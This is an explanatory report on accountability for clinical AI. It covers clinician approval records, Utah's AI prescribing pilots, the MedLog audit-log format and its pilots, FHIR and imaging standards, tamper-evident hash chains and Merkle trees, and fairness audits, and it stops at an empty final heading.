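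The time a clinician spends on a review is easy to log but hard to interpret. An expert may recognise a normal scan within seconds, while a note left open during a ten-minute phone call looks like ten minutes of careful reading. A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure brought participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. It didn't make automation bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. A short review is therefore weak evidence that a clinician didn't check a particular case, but thousands of one-second reviews are stronger evidence that cases are being approved without proper checks.

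Changes to a draft prove that someone opened it, but not that anyone checked the facts, since the only change may be a corrected comma. An unedited note isn't suspicious in itself, because a good draft may need no changes. If managers start to treat edits as a sign of diligence, staff will learn to make a few edits just to appear diligent.

Written reasons can be the most informative record. "More breathless since this afternoon, repeat the lactate" would have shown that the consultant had weighed the examination against the score. However, people don't always know what influenced them. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' accuracy overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to its misleading influence. In interviews, the clinicians denied that it had misled them. If clinicians have to give a reason for every approval,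 they may also enter stock phrases or text that another AI wrote.

All four records are more useful for finding a pattern across cases than for settling a single case. A doctor who never disagrees with the software, even when its outputs later prove wrong, is probably not checking them. A hospital could test for this directly by adding known errors to the outputs under review, as the experiments did, so long as someone removed the errors before they could affect a patient.

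### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

All this assumes that a doctor's check is useful. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) makes that less certain. In the study, published in *Science* on 22 October, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

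In 100 of the emergency cases, the AI is right in 80 and the doctor in 47, so the AI alone is right in 33 more cases than the doctor alone. If the doctor overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 80% to 47%, and if the doctor always accepted the AI's answer, it would stay at 80%. Approval improves the result only if the doctor can pick out the disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

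Doctors may not be good at using a model's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

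A doctor may not have to be a better diagnostician than a machine to catch its mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* gives this some support. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of responses from the model AMIE. Cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, and assessments by a cardiologist working with AMIE had fewer errors overall. But many of the mistakes were mild and easy to check, such as assuming the patient's sex. A wrong diagnosis that fits all the available facts would be much harder to catch.

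Doctors may also have information that the software lacks. Janhonen and colleagues imagine an algorithm that sends home a patient who struggles to walk even on level ground, with no data showing that the patient lives up several flights of stairs. A simulated case can't test this well, because the simulation already contains everything relevant. A generalist would also normally pass Microsoft's hardest cases to a specialist, so the 36% is little evidence of how a hospital's doctors would do together.

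Some also argue that patients need a person who can answer for their care, even if that person doesn't improve accuracy. That is a reason to make someone responsible, but a poor reason to ask for a signature on every output. Signing the AI's diagnosis doesn't make a doctor able to answer for it if they can't tell when the AI is wrong, and the doctor may be there only to take the blame. It would be more honest to ask doctors to approve what they can judge, such as whether the patient's history is correct and whether the treatment suits the patient's life, and to hold the company and the hospital answerable for the diagnostic accuracy the doctors relied on.

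### Decisions that nobody approved individually

Utah's prescription pilots are designed to eventually operate without a doctor approving each case. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 about Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board wanted the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription can require a new clinical decision. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the later phases are meant to remove that review.

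Utah kept the pilot but tightened its rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the first phase originally covered 250 prescriptions in total, not 250 in each group of medicines, and that moving to the next phase still requires the state's permission. The list of drugs no longer includes butalbital and flecainide. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026 and doesn't renew automatically, so the state has to decide on any extension.

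The evidence for reducing review is mostly the high rate of agreement between the doctors and the AI during the first five months. Doctors who didn't accept a recommendation to renew wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When the AI passed a case to a doctor, the doctor considered this overcautious 31% of the time. The doctors evidently weren't approving everything. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better benchmark than 100%, since doctors often disagree. But the doctors judged the renewals from information that the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, two doctors could agree with it and with each other and still be wrong.

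Even after the reviews stop, a doctor's name will appear on every renewal. The state says a licensed physician approves each one, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. A physician who approves a protocol has not seen the patient's request, so the name on the prescription isn't evidence that anyone judged that request. The physician can still answer for the protocol, including which medicines it covers and when a request must go to a human. The insurer's doctor who approves a rule is in a similar position, but here the state openly acknowledges the arrangement.

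A newer pilot goes further by letting an app write new prescriptions. The app, from the company Nolla Health, has prescribed eight acne creams and gels since 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. They check those for the next 400 patients after they are issued, in weekly reviews. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, which should make it easier to report bad results than if everyone involved worked for the company.

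Spot checks can estimate how often the system goes wrong, but they can easily miss rare errors. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. A patient harmed by a bad reaction would probably find that no doctor had looked at the prescription beforehand. To learn who should be held responsible, the patient would need to know who wrote the protocol, which version of the software applied it, and what evidence the state relied on when it let the checks fall to 10%.

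## What an audit trail for clinical AI records

A patient who reacts badly to an AI-written prescription can find out which version of the software wrote it only if a person or program recorded the version at the time. The same is true of the low score in the hypothetical intensive care case. Hospitals already log much automatically, but they set up these logs to track people's use of patient files, and the logs don't record most of what a model does.

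### What hospital systems already log

Health-record software adds an entry to its audit log when someone opens or changes a patient's record. In eHealth Infrastructure's *Logging model*, a guide for developers of Danish telemedicine services, an entry contains the event, its time, the user or service responsible, and the data affected. Imaging systems keep similar logs. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), part of the international standard for medical images, has codes for creating, reading, updating and deleting data, and for running a program.

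A hospital can use these logs to check, for instance, whether an employee looked at a neighbour's test results. Researchers have also used audit logs to measure how efficiently hospitals work and to relate staff's use of the records to how long patients stayed, in studies cited by Noori and colleagues.

In the invented case, the audit log might show that the junior doctor opened the chart at 22:05 and the consultant signed the plan at 22:40, and perhaps that a prediction program ran at 22:00. It wouldn't contain the score, the model version or the 20-hour-old lactate result. The model recalculated the score every few minutes, so nobody could later look up the score the junior doctor saw unless another system had stored it.

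### How MedLog builds a record

Noori and colleagues designed a logging format called MedLog to fill this gap, and first posted it in October 2025. They modelled it on syslog, a common format for sending event records from different makers' computers to a central log, so that an engineer investigating a breakdown can search one log instead of dozens. MedLog creates a record each time a model runs, whether a doctor's question, a timer or another AI system triggered the run.

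Each record has nine fields. The header contains the time, the record's identifiers and the MedLog version. The model field gives the model's name and version, with links to documents about how the developer built and tested it. The user field identifies whatever called the model, and the target field identifies the patient or insurance claim that the result concerns. The inputs field contains the data that went into the model, including the full prompt for a language model.

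The internal artifacts field is for by-products of the calculation, such as a chain of thought, a confidence estimate or documents the software looked up. The outputs field contains what the software presented to a clinician or patient. The outcomes field covers the treatment that followed and the patient's progress, and the feedback field is for users' ratings and comments.

The *MedLog API Specification*, from Zitnik Lab, a Harvard group behind the project, builds a record from five kinds of message: the start of a run, an internal artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome, and feedback. The first message is logged when the model starts, before there is any result, so a run that crashes still leaves a trace. The outcome might arrive days after the rest. Messages are "write-once": software can add new ones through MedLog but can't edit old ones. Someone with direct access to the database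 might still be able to edit them, unless the hospital also uses tamper-evident storage.

The specification requires every message to have its own event ID. A message can also have a run ID, shared by all messages from one run, and a parent event ID, which points to the message it expands on. Because these two are optional, a message reporting a patient's collapse could follow the specification and still be hard to match to any score. A hospital that wants to trace decisions should require at least one of the linking IDs.

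### A record for the intensive care case

The table shows what a full MedLog record might contain for the 10 p.m. score. The values are invented, and the model runs every five minutes, as BEACON does in Bern.

| Field | When the entry arrives | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 22:00 | Event ID, run ID, hospital server, time the software fetched the data (21:59), MedLog version |
| Model | 22:00 | Circulatory failure model, version 4.2, with the hospital's alarm settings and links to the company's documents |
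| User | 22:00 | The scheduled job that recalculates scores |
| Target | 22:00 | The patient's medical record number |
| Inputs | 22:00 | Lactate 1.3 mmol/L from a sample taken at 02:00; latest blood pressure, heart rate and other measurements, each with its time |
| Internal artifacts | 22:00 | Estimated influence of each input, with the age of the lactate result lowering the score most |
| Outputs | 22:00 | Risk of 0.02, no alarm, and a copy of the bedside screen |
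| Outcomes | 22:40, then 02:00 | Consultant signs plan not to escalate treatment; blood pressure collapses. Linked to the score only by time |
| Feedback | Never | None |

With this record, a reviewer could see within minutes that the reassuring score came with an old blood test. MedLog does not require the copy of the screen, since the score of 0.02 alone would be enough to fill the outputs field.

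The record covers a single run, and the scheduled job would have produced about 240 such records since the nurse took the sample. To find the score that the junior doctor saw, an investigator would have to match the times in MedLog with those in the health record's audit log, so the two systems' clocks must agree. If the junior doctor only glanced at the bedside screen, neither log would show it.

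### Connecting the record to other data

The history of a blood result may partly explain a bad decision, so Noori and colleagues map MedLog onto PROV, a general model of provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. A MedLog record is an entity, a run of the model is an activity, and the model and its user are agents.

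The same scheme can describe the data. In the invented case, the 22:00 run used one entity, the lactate result, and generated another, the score. If each system had recorded its part, an investigator could trace the score back through the run, the lactate result and the laboratory's analysis to the nurse's sample. Listing the model as an agent means only that it took part, not that it is answerable to the family.

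An example from Israel shows why the history of an input can matter. Clalit Health Services uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In March 2023, its laboratories switched to a new kit for measuring an enzyme called LDH, and the recorded levels gradually changed. Clalit's monitoring system detected the shift in mid-2023. When researchers simulated leaving it uncorrected for 18 months, the risk scores of nearly 10% of patients changed by more than 0.1 percentage points, and those of about 1% changed by more than one percentage point. These changes are small, but LDH was only one of the model's 48 inputs. A log containing only the LDH value would not show that a different kit had produced it.

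For clinical data, MedLog can use FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health information. FHIR divides a patient's data into "resources", such as Patient for personal details, Observation for a test result and Practitioner for a member of staff. The target field in the invented record could point to the woman's Patient resource, and the inputs field to the Observation with her lactate level. FHIR also has an AuditEvent resource for the entries that audit logs already contain. If MedLog and the audit log both point to the same Patient and Practitioner resources, their entries are much easier to match.

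### Following an AI agent's steps

An AI agent may run several models to handle one request. Suppose a patient asks to renew a blood pressure medicine. One model might generate questions about side effects, a second might look up whether the service can renew the drug, and a third might write the recommendation. MedLog would record each step and group the records under a shared run ID. Parent event IDs would show which step led to which. If the agent renewed the wrong drug, an investigator could trace the steps backwards and might find that the second model had looked up a medicine with a similar name.

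It can be hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, because an agent may call other programs, search documents and change its stored memory along the way. Memory is especially awkward because a mistaken note about a patient that an agent stores on Monday can cause an error in a different run on Friday. MedLog can hold a copy of the agent's memory among the internal artifacts, but that field is optional. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated MedLog on agents and that the format may need to change.

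### How much to record and keep

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. To limit this, they propose two levels of logging. A compact record contains the core fields, and a detailed trace adds the internal artifacts. A hospital might collect detailed traces for every run during a trial or after a major update, and otherwise only for a random sample or for runs that look risky. It could also delete detailed traces sooner than compact records, subject to legal retention periods.

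A policy of keeping only the runs that look risky would have discarded the invented case, because its score was low and nothing else about the run looked risky. The wearable monitoring pilot in Vietnam had a more serious version of this problem. Its software created a MedLog record only when the model estimated a more than 50% chance of severe disease, so a patient whom the model wrongly rated as safe would have left no record at all. Noori and colleagues recognise that selective logging favours cases already known to be unusual.

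Random sampling is fairer, but it works better for models that run often. With a new score every five minutes, a 1% sample keeps about three scores a day for each patient, which may be enough to show that the lactate result was getting old. If a language model answers a doctor's question once, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing the only record. To trace individual decisions, a hospital needs at least a compact record of every run, including the inputs, though it can be more selective about detailed traces.

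A record can also save space by pointing to data stored elsewhere, as in Bern, where each record referred to cells in the hospital's research database. A pointer works well for a scan that never changes, but for blood results it is safe only if the database keeps the old value when the laboratory issues a correction.

For clinics with little computing equipment, Noori and colleagues suggest recording just the header, model and outputs at first, and uploading records when a connection is available. Such a record would be better than none, but it would contain the invented patient's score of 0.02 without the information the score was based on.

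### What the four pilots found

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) describes the format as validated in four real-world pilots. The pilots differ widely in size and in how close the AI was to a treatment decision.

| Place | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicted circulatory and respiratory failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
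| San Diego | Answered questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted which patients would miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The Bern pilot provides the best evidence that logging inputs can reveal a hidden fault. Noori and colleagues looked at patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. BEACON's predicted risk for them averaged 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The records came from only 72 patients, and probably few of them went more than 22 hours without a test, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

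BEACON's developers had expected a problem like this and tested for it before the model went into use, but found only a minor effect. Their analysis had left out times when a patient's lactate or blood pressure measurement was missing, which is when old data are most likely to mislead the model. A company can therefore miss a fault it tested for, and a hospital's own logs may be the first place the fault shows up.

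The same records couldn't show whether BEACON's alarms had prompted the extra lactate tests that followed them. After the researchers adjusted for the time since the previous test, a test at any given moment was still about 1.8 times as likely after an alarm as at comparison times (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), but this doesn't show why doctors ordered the tests. The reason is even harder to infer for a single patient, because an alarm at 15:00 and a blood test at 15:20 could easily be a coincidence. The doctor could have settled the question by writing a short note of the reason when ordering the test.

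In the Vietnam pilot, the alerts went to a study clinician who took no part in the patients' care, and the treating doctors didn't know about them. The software marked an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. These labels don't record whether the clinician agreed with the alert, and they had no effect on treatment, so the pilot can't show how a treating doctor would use such a system.

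It did show the value of recording a clinician's opinion at the time. The study clinician commented on 1,105 alerts. Noori and colleagues compared the comments on one patient, who developed severe tetanus, with what happened later. The clinician had dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. The clinician had confirmed eight other alerts, and at least 20 alerts were false alarms. A hospital that logged only the alerts could not have told which dismissals were correct.

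The San Diego system used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, to read patients' notes and fill in a quality report on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software ran each question through the model seven times and used the most common answer. On average, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant and 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis, a question that requires more interpretation.

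Consistent answers can still be wrong, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy, but they are a good reason to log every answer. If the model answers six times that a patient had severe sepsis and once that the patient did not, the finished report contains just "yes", and only the log shows that the answers differed. The report describes past care, so errors in it affect the hospital's published performance more than the patient.

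New York's model came from Epic, a large health-record company, and staff could use its scores to decide whom to phone or when to book two patients into the same slot. The model was only modestly accurate. Given one patient who attended and one who didn't, it gave the absentee the higher risk score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During severe weather, more patients missed their appointments and the model became less accurate. The pilot showed that a hospital group can log millions of predictions during routine work.

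For each appointment, however, the researchers analysed only the last prediction before it took place, which makes sense for measuring accuracy. But a patient who waited two hours because of double booking would need to know the score on the day the scheduler made the booking, perhaps weeks earlier. The researchers used the logs to find useful patterns across many records, but none of the pilots tested whether an inquiry could reconstruct one disputed decision and identify the people responsible for it.

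### Inputs and people

MedLog can trace a decision to its inputs, provided that the hospital logs every run and keeps the original data. Noori and colleagues point out that it can't cover a chatbot that a doctor consults on a personal phone. But for software that the hospital controls, the record contains nearly everything a reviewer needs. The hospital can collect this record without waiting for each supplier to cooperate, by placing a logging program where other software calls the model and leaving the model unchanged.

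The audit trail is much less useful for tracing a decision to people. The user field only has to name the program that directly called the model. In the invented case, that is a scheduled job, and nobody on the ward asked for the 22:00 score. Noori and colleagues recommend also listing the people behind the call where possible, and note that this is easier in an outpatient clinic than on a ward where a team shares the work. Even a complete list would name only the people who started the run, but the important person is often the one who relied on the result.

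There is also no separate field or message for approval. A hospital could enter the consultant's plan as an outcome, because that field includes clinical actions, or it could enter "accepted" as feedback. If two hospitals chose differently, nobody could compare their approval records. Neither option fits well. The outcomes field mixes doctors' decisions with events that nobody decided, such as a collapse. Feedback describes how good the output was, and a doctor can call an alert useful and still decide not to act on it.

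Deciding where to keep the record is also difficult. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's outputs in the health record and storing only pointers to them in MedLog. In the United States, this would allow a hospital to keep MedLog outside the legal medical record, which limits how widely sensitive data spread. But people investigating a death usually start with the medical record. At the NHS trust that Nouis and colleagues studied, the AI's logs were already outside the process for examining serious failures of care, and a separate legal status could make that kind of gap permanent. Noori and colleagues also propose including AI records when patients download their health data, which would help patients more than just being assured that a log exists.

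### Other designs and standards

HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, instead attaches information about AI to the patient's data. Its draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires software to label every resource that AI created or changed. The label can apply to a whole document or to one item in it, such as a diagnosis code. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a blog post about the draft, explains that this should help people and software that later use the data to judge whether they need further review. The label travels with the data to the next hospital, whereas a log might stay behind.

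The label alone doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed it. That information goes into a FHIR Provenance resource, which can name the AI as author and a person as verifier, and can list the prompt, the patient data and the model's documentation. But Provenance is optional under the guide, so a hospital could comply fully without naming any clinician. HL7's own *AI Transparency on FHIR* (2025) includes a Provenance entry that names GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as the author of a list of codes and John F. Moehrke as its verifier. The entry identifies someone who can answer questions about the list, but it doesn't record how closely that person checked it.

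The guide would also be hard to apply to the invented case, because labels suit a draft note much better than a warning that changes a doctor's mind. If the hospital saved the score in the patient's record, the score would need a label. But the consultant wrote the plan, and it is unclear whether seeing the score first would make the plan AI-influenced data.

The closest thing to a proper approval field comes from radiology. *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) is a trial-use specification from IHE, an organisation that works out how hospital systems should apply existing standards. It has codes to record whether the reviewer accepted, modified or rejected each AI finding in a scan, and to mark findings the reviewer added because the AI missed them, couldn't assess them or didn't assess them. One named person, the "verifying observer", is responsible for the outcome. If an AI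 system marked three spots on a lung scan, for example, the radiologist might reject one, accept one, correct the size of the third and add a fourth. Other doctors would see only the three confirmed findings, while authorised staff could still retrieve the AI's original version.

AIRA is much better than a single signature because it ties the approval to a particular finding, but it shares some weaknesses with other approvals. When a hospital uses AIRA to monitor an AI system's performance, reviewers mark the errors, and unmarked findings count as accepted. A later reader may be unable to tell whether the radiologist checked an unmarked finding or skipped it. If a second person reassesses the findings, that person's name replaces the first in the current version, so an investigator has to retrieve the earlier version to see the first name. AIRA also covers only imaging. In *IHE AI Profiles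 for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (2026), Kämmerer places it in a series with IHE's specifications for AI workflow, AI results and integrated reporting, and a doctor deciding on treatment in intensive care uses none of them.

| Design | Inputs and model version | Clinician's approval | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record audit log | Not recorded | Shows who signed, but not which AI output they used | Use of the health record |
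| MedLog | Recorded for each run | No separate field | Any medical AI |
| AI Transparency on FHIR | Optional | Optional, as a named verifier | Data that AI created or changed |
| AIRA | Points to the images and the AI's findings | Recorded for each finding | Medical imaging |

General standards for logging AI are also being drafted. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), a draft international standard numbered 24970, went to a vote that ended in February 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European version of that draft, includes requirements for logging events and a model of the information to log. A companion European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), isn't specific to any sector. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither standard was final, although both support the logging rules in the European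 Union's AI Act. These standards may lead suppliers to build logging into their products. However, standards for every kind of AI are unlikely to require hospitals to log the age of a blood test or define what counts as a consultant's approval, so hospitals would still need a clinical format.

### Adding approval to the record

The simplest improvement to MedLog would be a sixth kind of message for approvals, using AIRA's codes for accepting, modifying and rejecting an output. The message should be attached to the clinician's decision, not to each output. A model that runs every five minutes produces 288 scores a day for each patient, and no doctor could meaningfully approve them all. The consultant made one plan that evening, and one entry could list the outputs available for it.

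| Part of the entry | What it might contain for the consultant's plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Plan not to escalate treatment, signed at 22:40 |
| Person | The consultant, by name and role |
| AI output | Event ID of the 22:00 score, with a copy of the screen and a note of whether the consultant opened it |
| Other evidence | The junior doctor's examination, which found more breathlessness |
| View before the score | None, because the junior doctor had already reported low risk |
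| Action | Accepted the score as a reason not to order more tests |
| Reason | "Only slightly more breathless, blood pressure steady" |

Software could fill in the first three rows. The consultant would need to add a few words for the rest, and it would be reasonable to ask for them only when the decision is serious or the doctor's findings conflict with the AI's output. In this case, software might detect the conflict if the junior doctor had entered the breathlessness in the chart. The entry would belong in the medical record, where an inquiry would usually look, with a link to MedLog for the technical details.

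The hospital should also keep a record of how it set up the model, including who approved the version, the alarm settings and the screen, and who was responsible for monitoring the results. In Bern, for example, staff stopped passing on alarms from a patient's first hour in intensive care. If a patient later collapsed in that first hour, the doctors' records would show only that no alarm had reached them. A dated entry for the change, naming who approved it, would explain why. Such changes are rare compared with scores, so this record would be short, and it would let an investigator question people who never logged in on the night of the collapse.

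## Protecting the record and linking answers to sources

In the invented case, a full log record would show that the low score was based on a 20-hour-old blood test. The hospital keeps that log and may have to pay compensation, so it has a motive to hide this. Someone with direct access to the database could change the time of the lactate sample from 02:00 to 20:00, making the score appear to be based on a recent result. If the company kept the log instead, it would have a similar motive to hide a flaw in its model. Most hospitals and companies would never do this, but the family can't know that, and even an honest hospital can't prove that it left the log alone.

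A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from changing an entry, but it lets other people detect the change later.

### Hash chains

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a code of fixed length, often 32 bytes, that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change produces a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data that share a fingerprint.

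A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link the entries in a log:

1. The software begins with a fixed value, such as a row of zeros.
2. It joins the first entry to that value and calculates the fingerprint of the two together.
3. It joins the second entry to the first fingerprint and calculates a new fingerprint.
4. It repeats this for every later entry, so the latest fingerprint depends on all the entries so far and on their order.

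The fingerprint of entry *j* is h(j) = H(h(j−1) ‖ e(j)), where H is the hash function, e(j) is the entry and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The table shows what happens if someone changes the 22:00 entry. Its fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 21:55 score | 4e1b | 4e1b |
| 22:00 score, with the lactate sample time | 9c07 | d25f |
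| 22:05 score | 71ae | 08b3 |
| 22:10 score | e630 | 5fc9 |

The chain alone is not enough, because whoever changes the entry can also recalculate all the later fingerprints and make the altered log look consistent. To make such changes detectable, the hospital has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside from time to time, a practice called anchoring. If a regulator had received e630 that night, an altered log with 5fc9 in its place would not match. The regulator would learn nothing about the patients from the fingerprint.

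The hospital can still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor. If it sends out a fingerprint every midnight, the 22:00 score and the plan signed at 22:40 are already protected when the patient collapses at 02:00. If it sends one only once a week, it might have several days after the collapse to change the score and the plan.

### Merkle trees

Checking one old entry in a hash chain is slow because the inspector must recalculate every fingerprint from that entry to the latest anchor. The New York pilot, which predicted missed appointments, produced 2,914,264 records. Even if the chain linked only a 32-byte fingerprint of each record, checking the first one against the last anchor would require about 93 megabytes of data.

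A Merkle tree makes this much easier. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, remains, and the hospital anchors that root.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the family wants to check the third. They calculate its fingerprint and join it to the fourth entry's fingerprint. They join the result to the combined fingerprint of the first two entries, and then to the combined fingerprint of the last four. If the final result matches the root that the regulator holds, the entry is unchanged. The family needs only three fingerprints from the hospital and doesn't see any other patient's record.

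Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the check. Twenty-one doublings cover 2,097,152 records, too few for New York, and 22 cover 4,194,304. Twenty-two fingerprints, or 704 bytes, are therefore enough to check one New York record.

### Constant-size evidence

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a standard form for the entries in a hash chain or Merkle tree. The software sorts the details of an event into a fixed number of fields, such as the inputs, the output and the model version, and calculates a fingerprint for each field. It then signs the set of fingerprints with a private key, a secret number held by whoever produces the log. Anyone with the original record and the matching public key can check the fingerprints and the signature. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, which has applied for patents on parts of the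 design.

Kao has found that 8 to 12 fields are often enough. Twelve 32-byte fingerprints take up 384 bytes, whether the event was a single risk score or the analysis of a large scan. As a result, an outsider can't guess from an entry's size what kind of event it describes, and every entry takes about the same time to check.

In tests on made-up events, a single processor core took 28.4 microseconds to create each signed entry, or about 35,000 entries a second. At that speed, creating entries for the 223,840 records from the Bern pilot would take less than seven seconds, so computing time is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected. A million entries need a few gigabytes of storage. Fitting the system to a hospital's older software would probably be harder, but Kao didn't measure that.

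Kao also proves that an attacker without the private key can't forge an entry, provided that the hash function and signatures are sound. But a hospital that runs its own log has the key and could sign a false replacement for the 22:00 entry, so this proof is more useful against hackers than against the hospital. Another of Kao's proofs does apply to the hospital. Even with the key, nobody can feasibly build two different chains that end in the same fingerprint, so replacing the entry would produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the outside copy.

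The proofs also assume that any two different events differ in at least one field. If the hospital's developers forgot to include the time of the blood sample, someone could change it without altering any fingerprint.

### Does a blockchain help?

A blockchain is a hash-linked log that several computers copy and extend under agreed rules. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) recommend a blockchain that only authorised institutions can join. Patient data would stay in the hospital's own storage, and the blockchain would hold only a fingerprint of each log entry. They cite earlier work in which an entry on a blockchain "cannot be modified at all".

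A blockchain makes records harder to alter only if its computers belong to organisations that wouldn't cooperate in a forgery. If one hospital runs them all, it can rewrite every copy, so the blockchain adds almost no protection beyond an ordinary hash chain and leaves the hospital with more software to maintain. Sending one fingerprint of the record a day to a regulator or another hospital would be cheaper and protect the record better.

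A blockchain makes more sense if a hospital, an AI company and an outside laboratory all write to one log and none of them trusts the others to keep it. Even then, each could keep its own log and send the log's fingerprints to the same independent body.

### What none of these methods can prove

An entry that nobody has altered may still have been wrong when it was recorded. If the laboratory's system sends the wrong time for a blood sample, a hash chain will preserve that error.

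These methods also can't prove that the log is complete. Deleting an anchored entry breaks the chain, but an event that the software never logged leaves no gap. Kao lists suppressing evidence as a possible attack, but the proofs don't cover unlogged events. A missing entry is easy to notice if a model runs every five minutes, because there should be 288 a day, but doctors don't question a language model on a schedule. The company could keep its own count of how often the model ran and compare it with the hospital's, which would reveal missing entries unless both wanted to hide the same run.

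### Searching the log for unfair treatment

If the log is intact, a hospital can search it for patterns that no single entry would reveal. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, tested this on 1,000 simulated patients. They made the men less likely than otherwise identical women to return to hospital within 30 days. They then trained two models to predict who would return: a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each prediction, the logs recorded the inputs, the model version and details of how the model had used the inputs.

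Among test patients who returned to hospital, the logistic regression correctly flagged 70.6% of the women but only 45.0% of the men, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The random forest's gap was much smaller, at 5.5 or 7.5 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), and could easily have been due to chance. The logs showed that the logistic regression subtracted the same amount from every man's score. When the researchers switched the recorded gender of 95 borderline patients, its prediction changed for 53 of them. The random forest's prediction changed for 31 of 78.

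The researchers repeated the test with gender effects from 0.1 to 0.8 on the model's scale and reported bias every time, but they didn't try an effect of zero. In all five runs, the model learned an effect 0.28 to 0.43 larger than the real one, so the audit might also have reported bias where there was none. The simulated men were in fact less likely to return, so their lower scores were partly correct. In a real hospital, a log of predictions wouldn't show whether such a difference was genuine or came from poor data about men.

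An auditor could also have found the gender penalty by inspecting the logistic regression, without any logs. The logs are more useful to an individual patient, who could learn how much being a man had lowered his score. The researchers didn't test tamper protection.

### Tying an answer to a medical source

When a doctor asks a language model how to treat a patient, the answer depends on medical knowledge as well as the patient's data. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages that it can use and cite in its answer.

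Alu and Oluwadare have designed a framework that combines this with a protected log, but they have not built a prototype. In their example, a doctor asks how much fluid to give a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The software translates "low blood pressure" into a standard medical term and retrieves an international sepsis guideline. The software then recommends 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and shows the doctor that this is a strong recommendation in the guideline, based on low-quality evidence. The log stores the question, the retrieved passage and the model's reasoning steps. It also records every update to the document collection, so an investigator could tell which edition of the guideline the software had used.

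Surprisingly, the proposed log entry has no field for the model version or the doctor's decision. It also stores the patient's data only as digital fingerprints, to protect privacy. An investigator could use a fingerprint to confirm a blood result found elsewhere, but couldn't read the result from it. The privacy protection may also be weak, because lactate has only a few hundred plausible values. Someone could calculate the fingerprint of each value and see which one matched, unless the software mixed in secret random data first.

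Alu and Oluwadare acknowledge that models sometimes cite the wrong passage, and suggest having a second AI model check each answer against its sources before the doctor sees it. Others have built similar checks. *VerifAI* (2026), for example, describes an open-source medical search engine that splits each answer into individual claims and compares them with the retrieved documents.

### How often the sources support the answer

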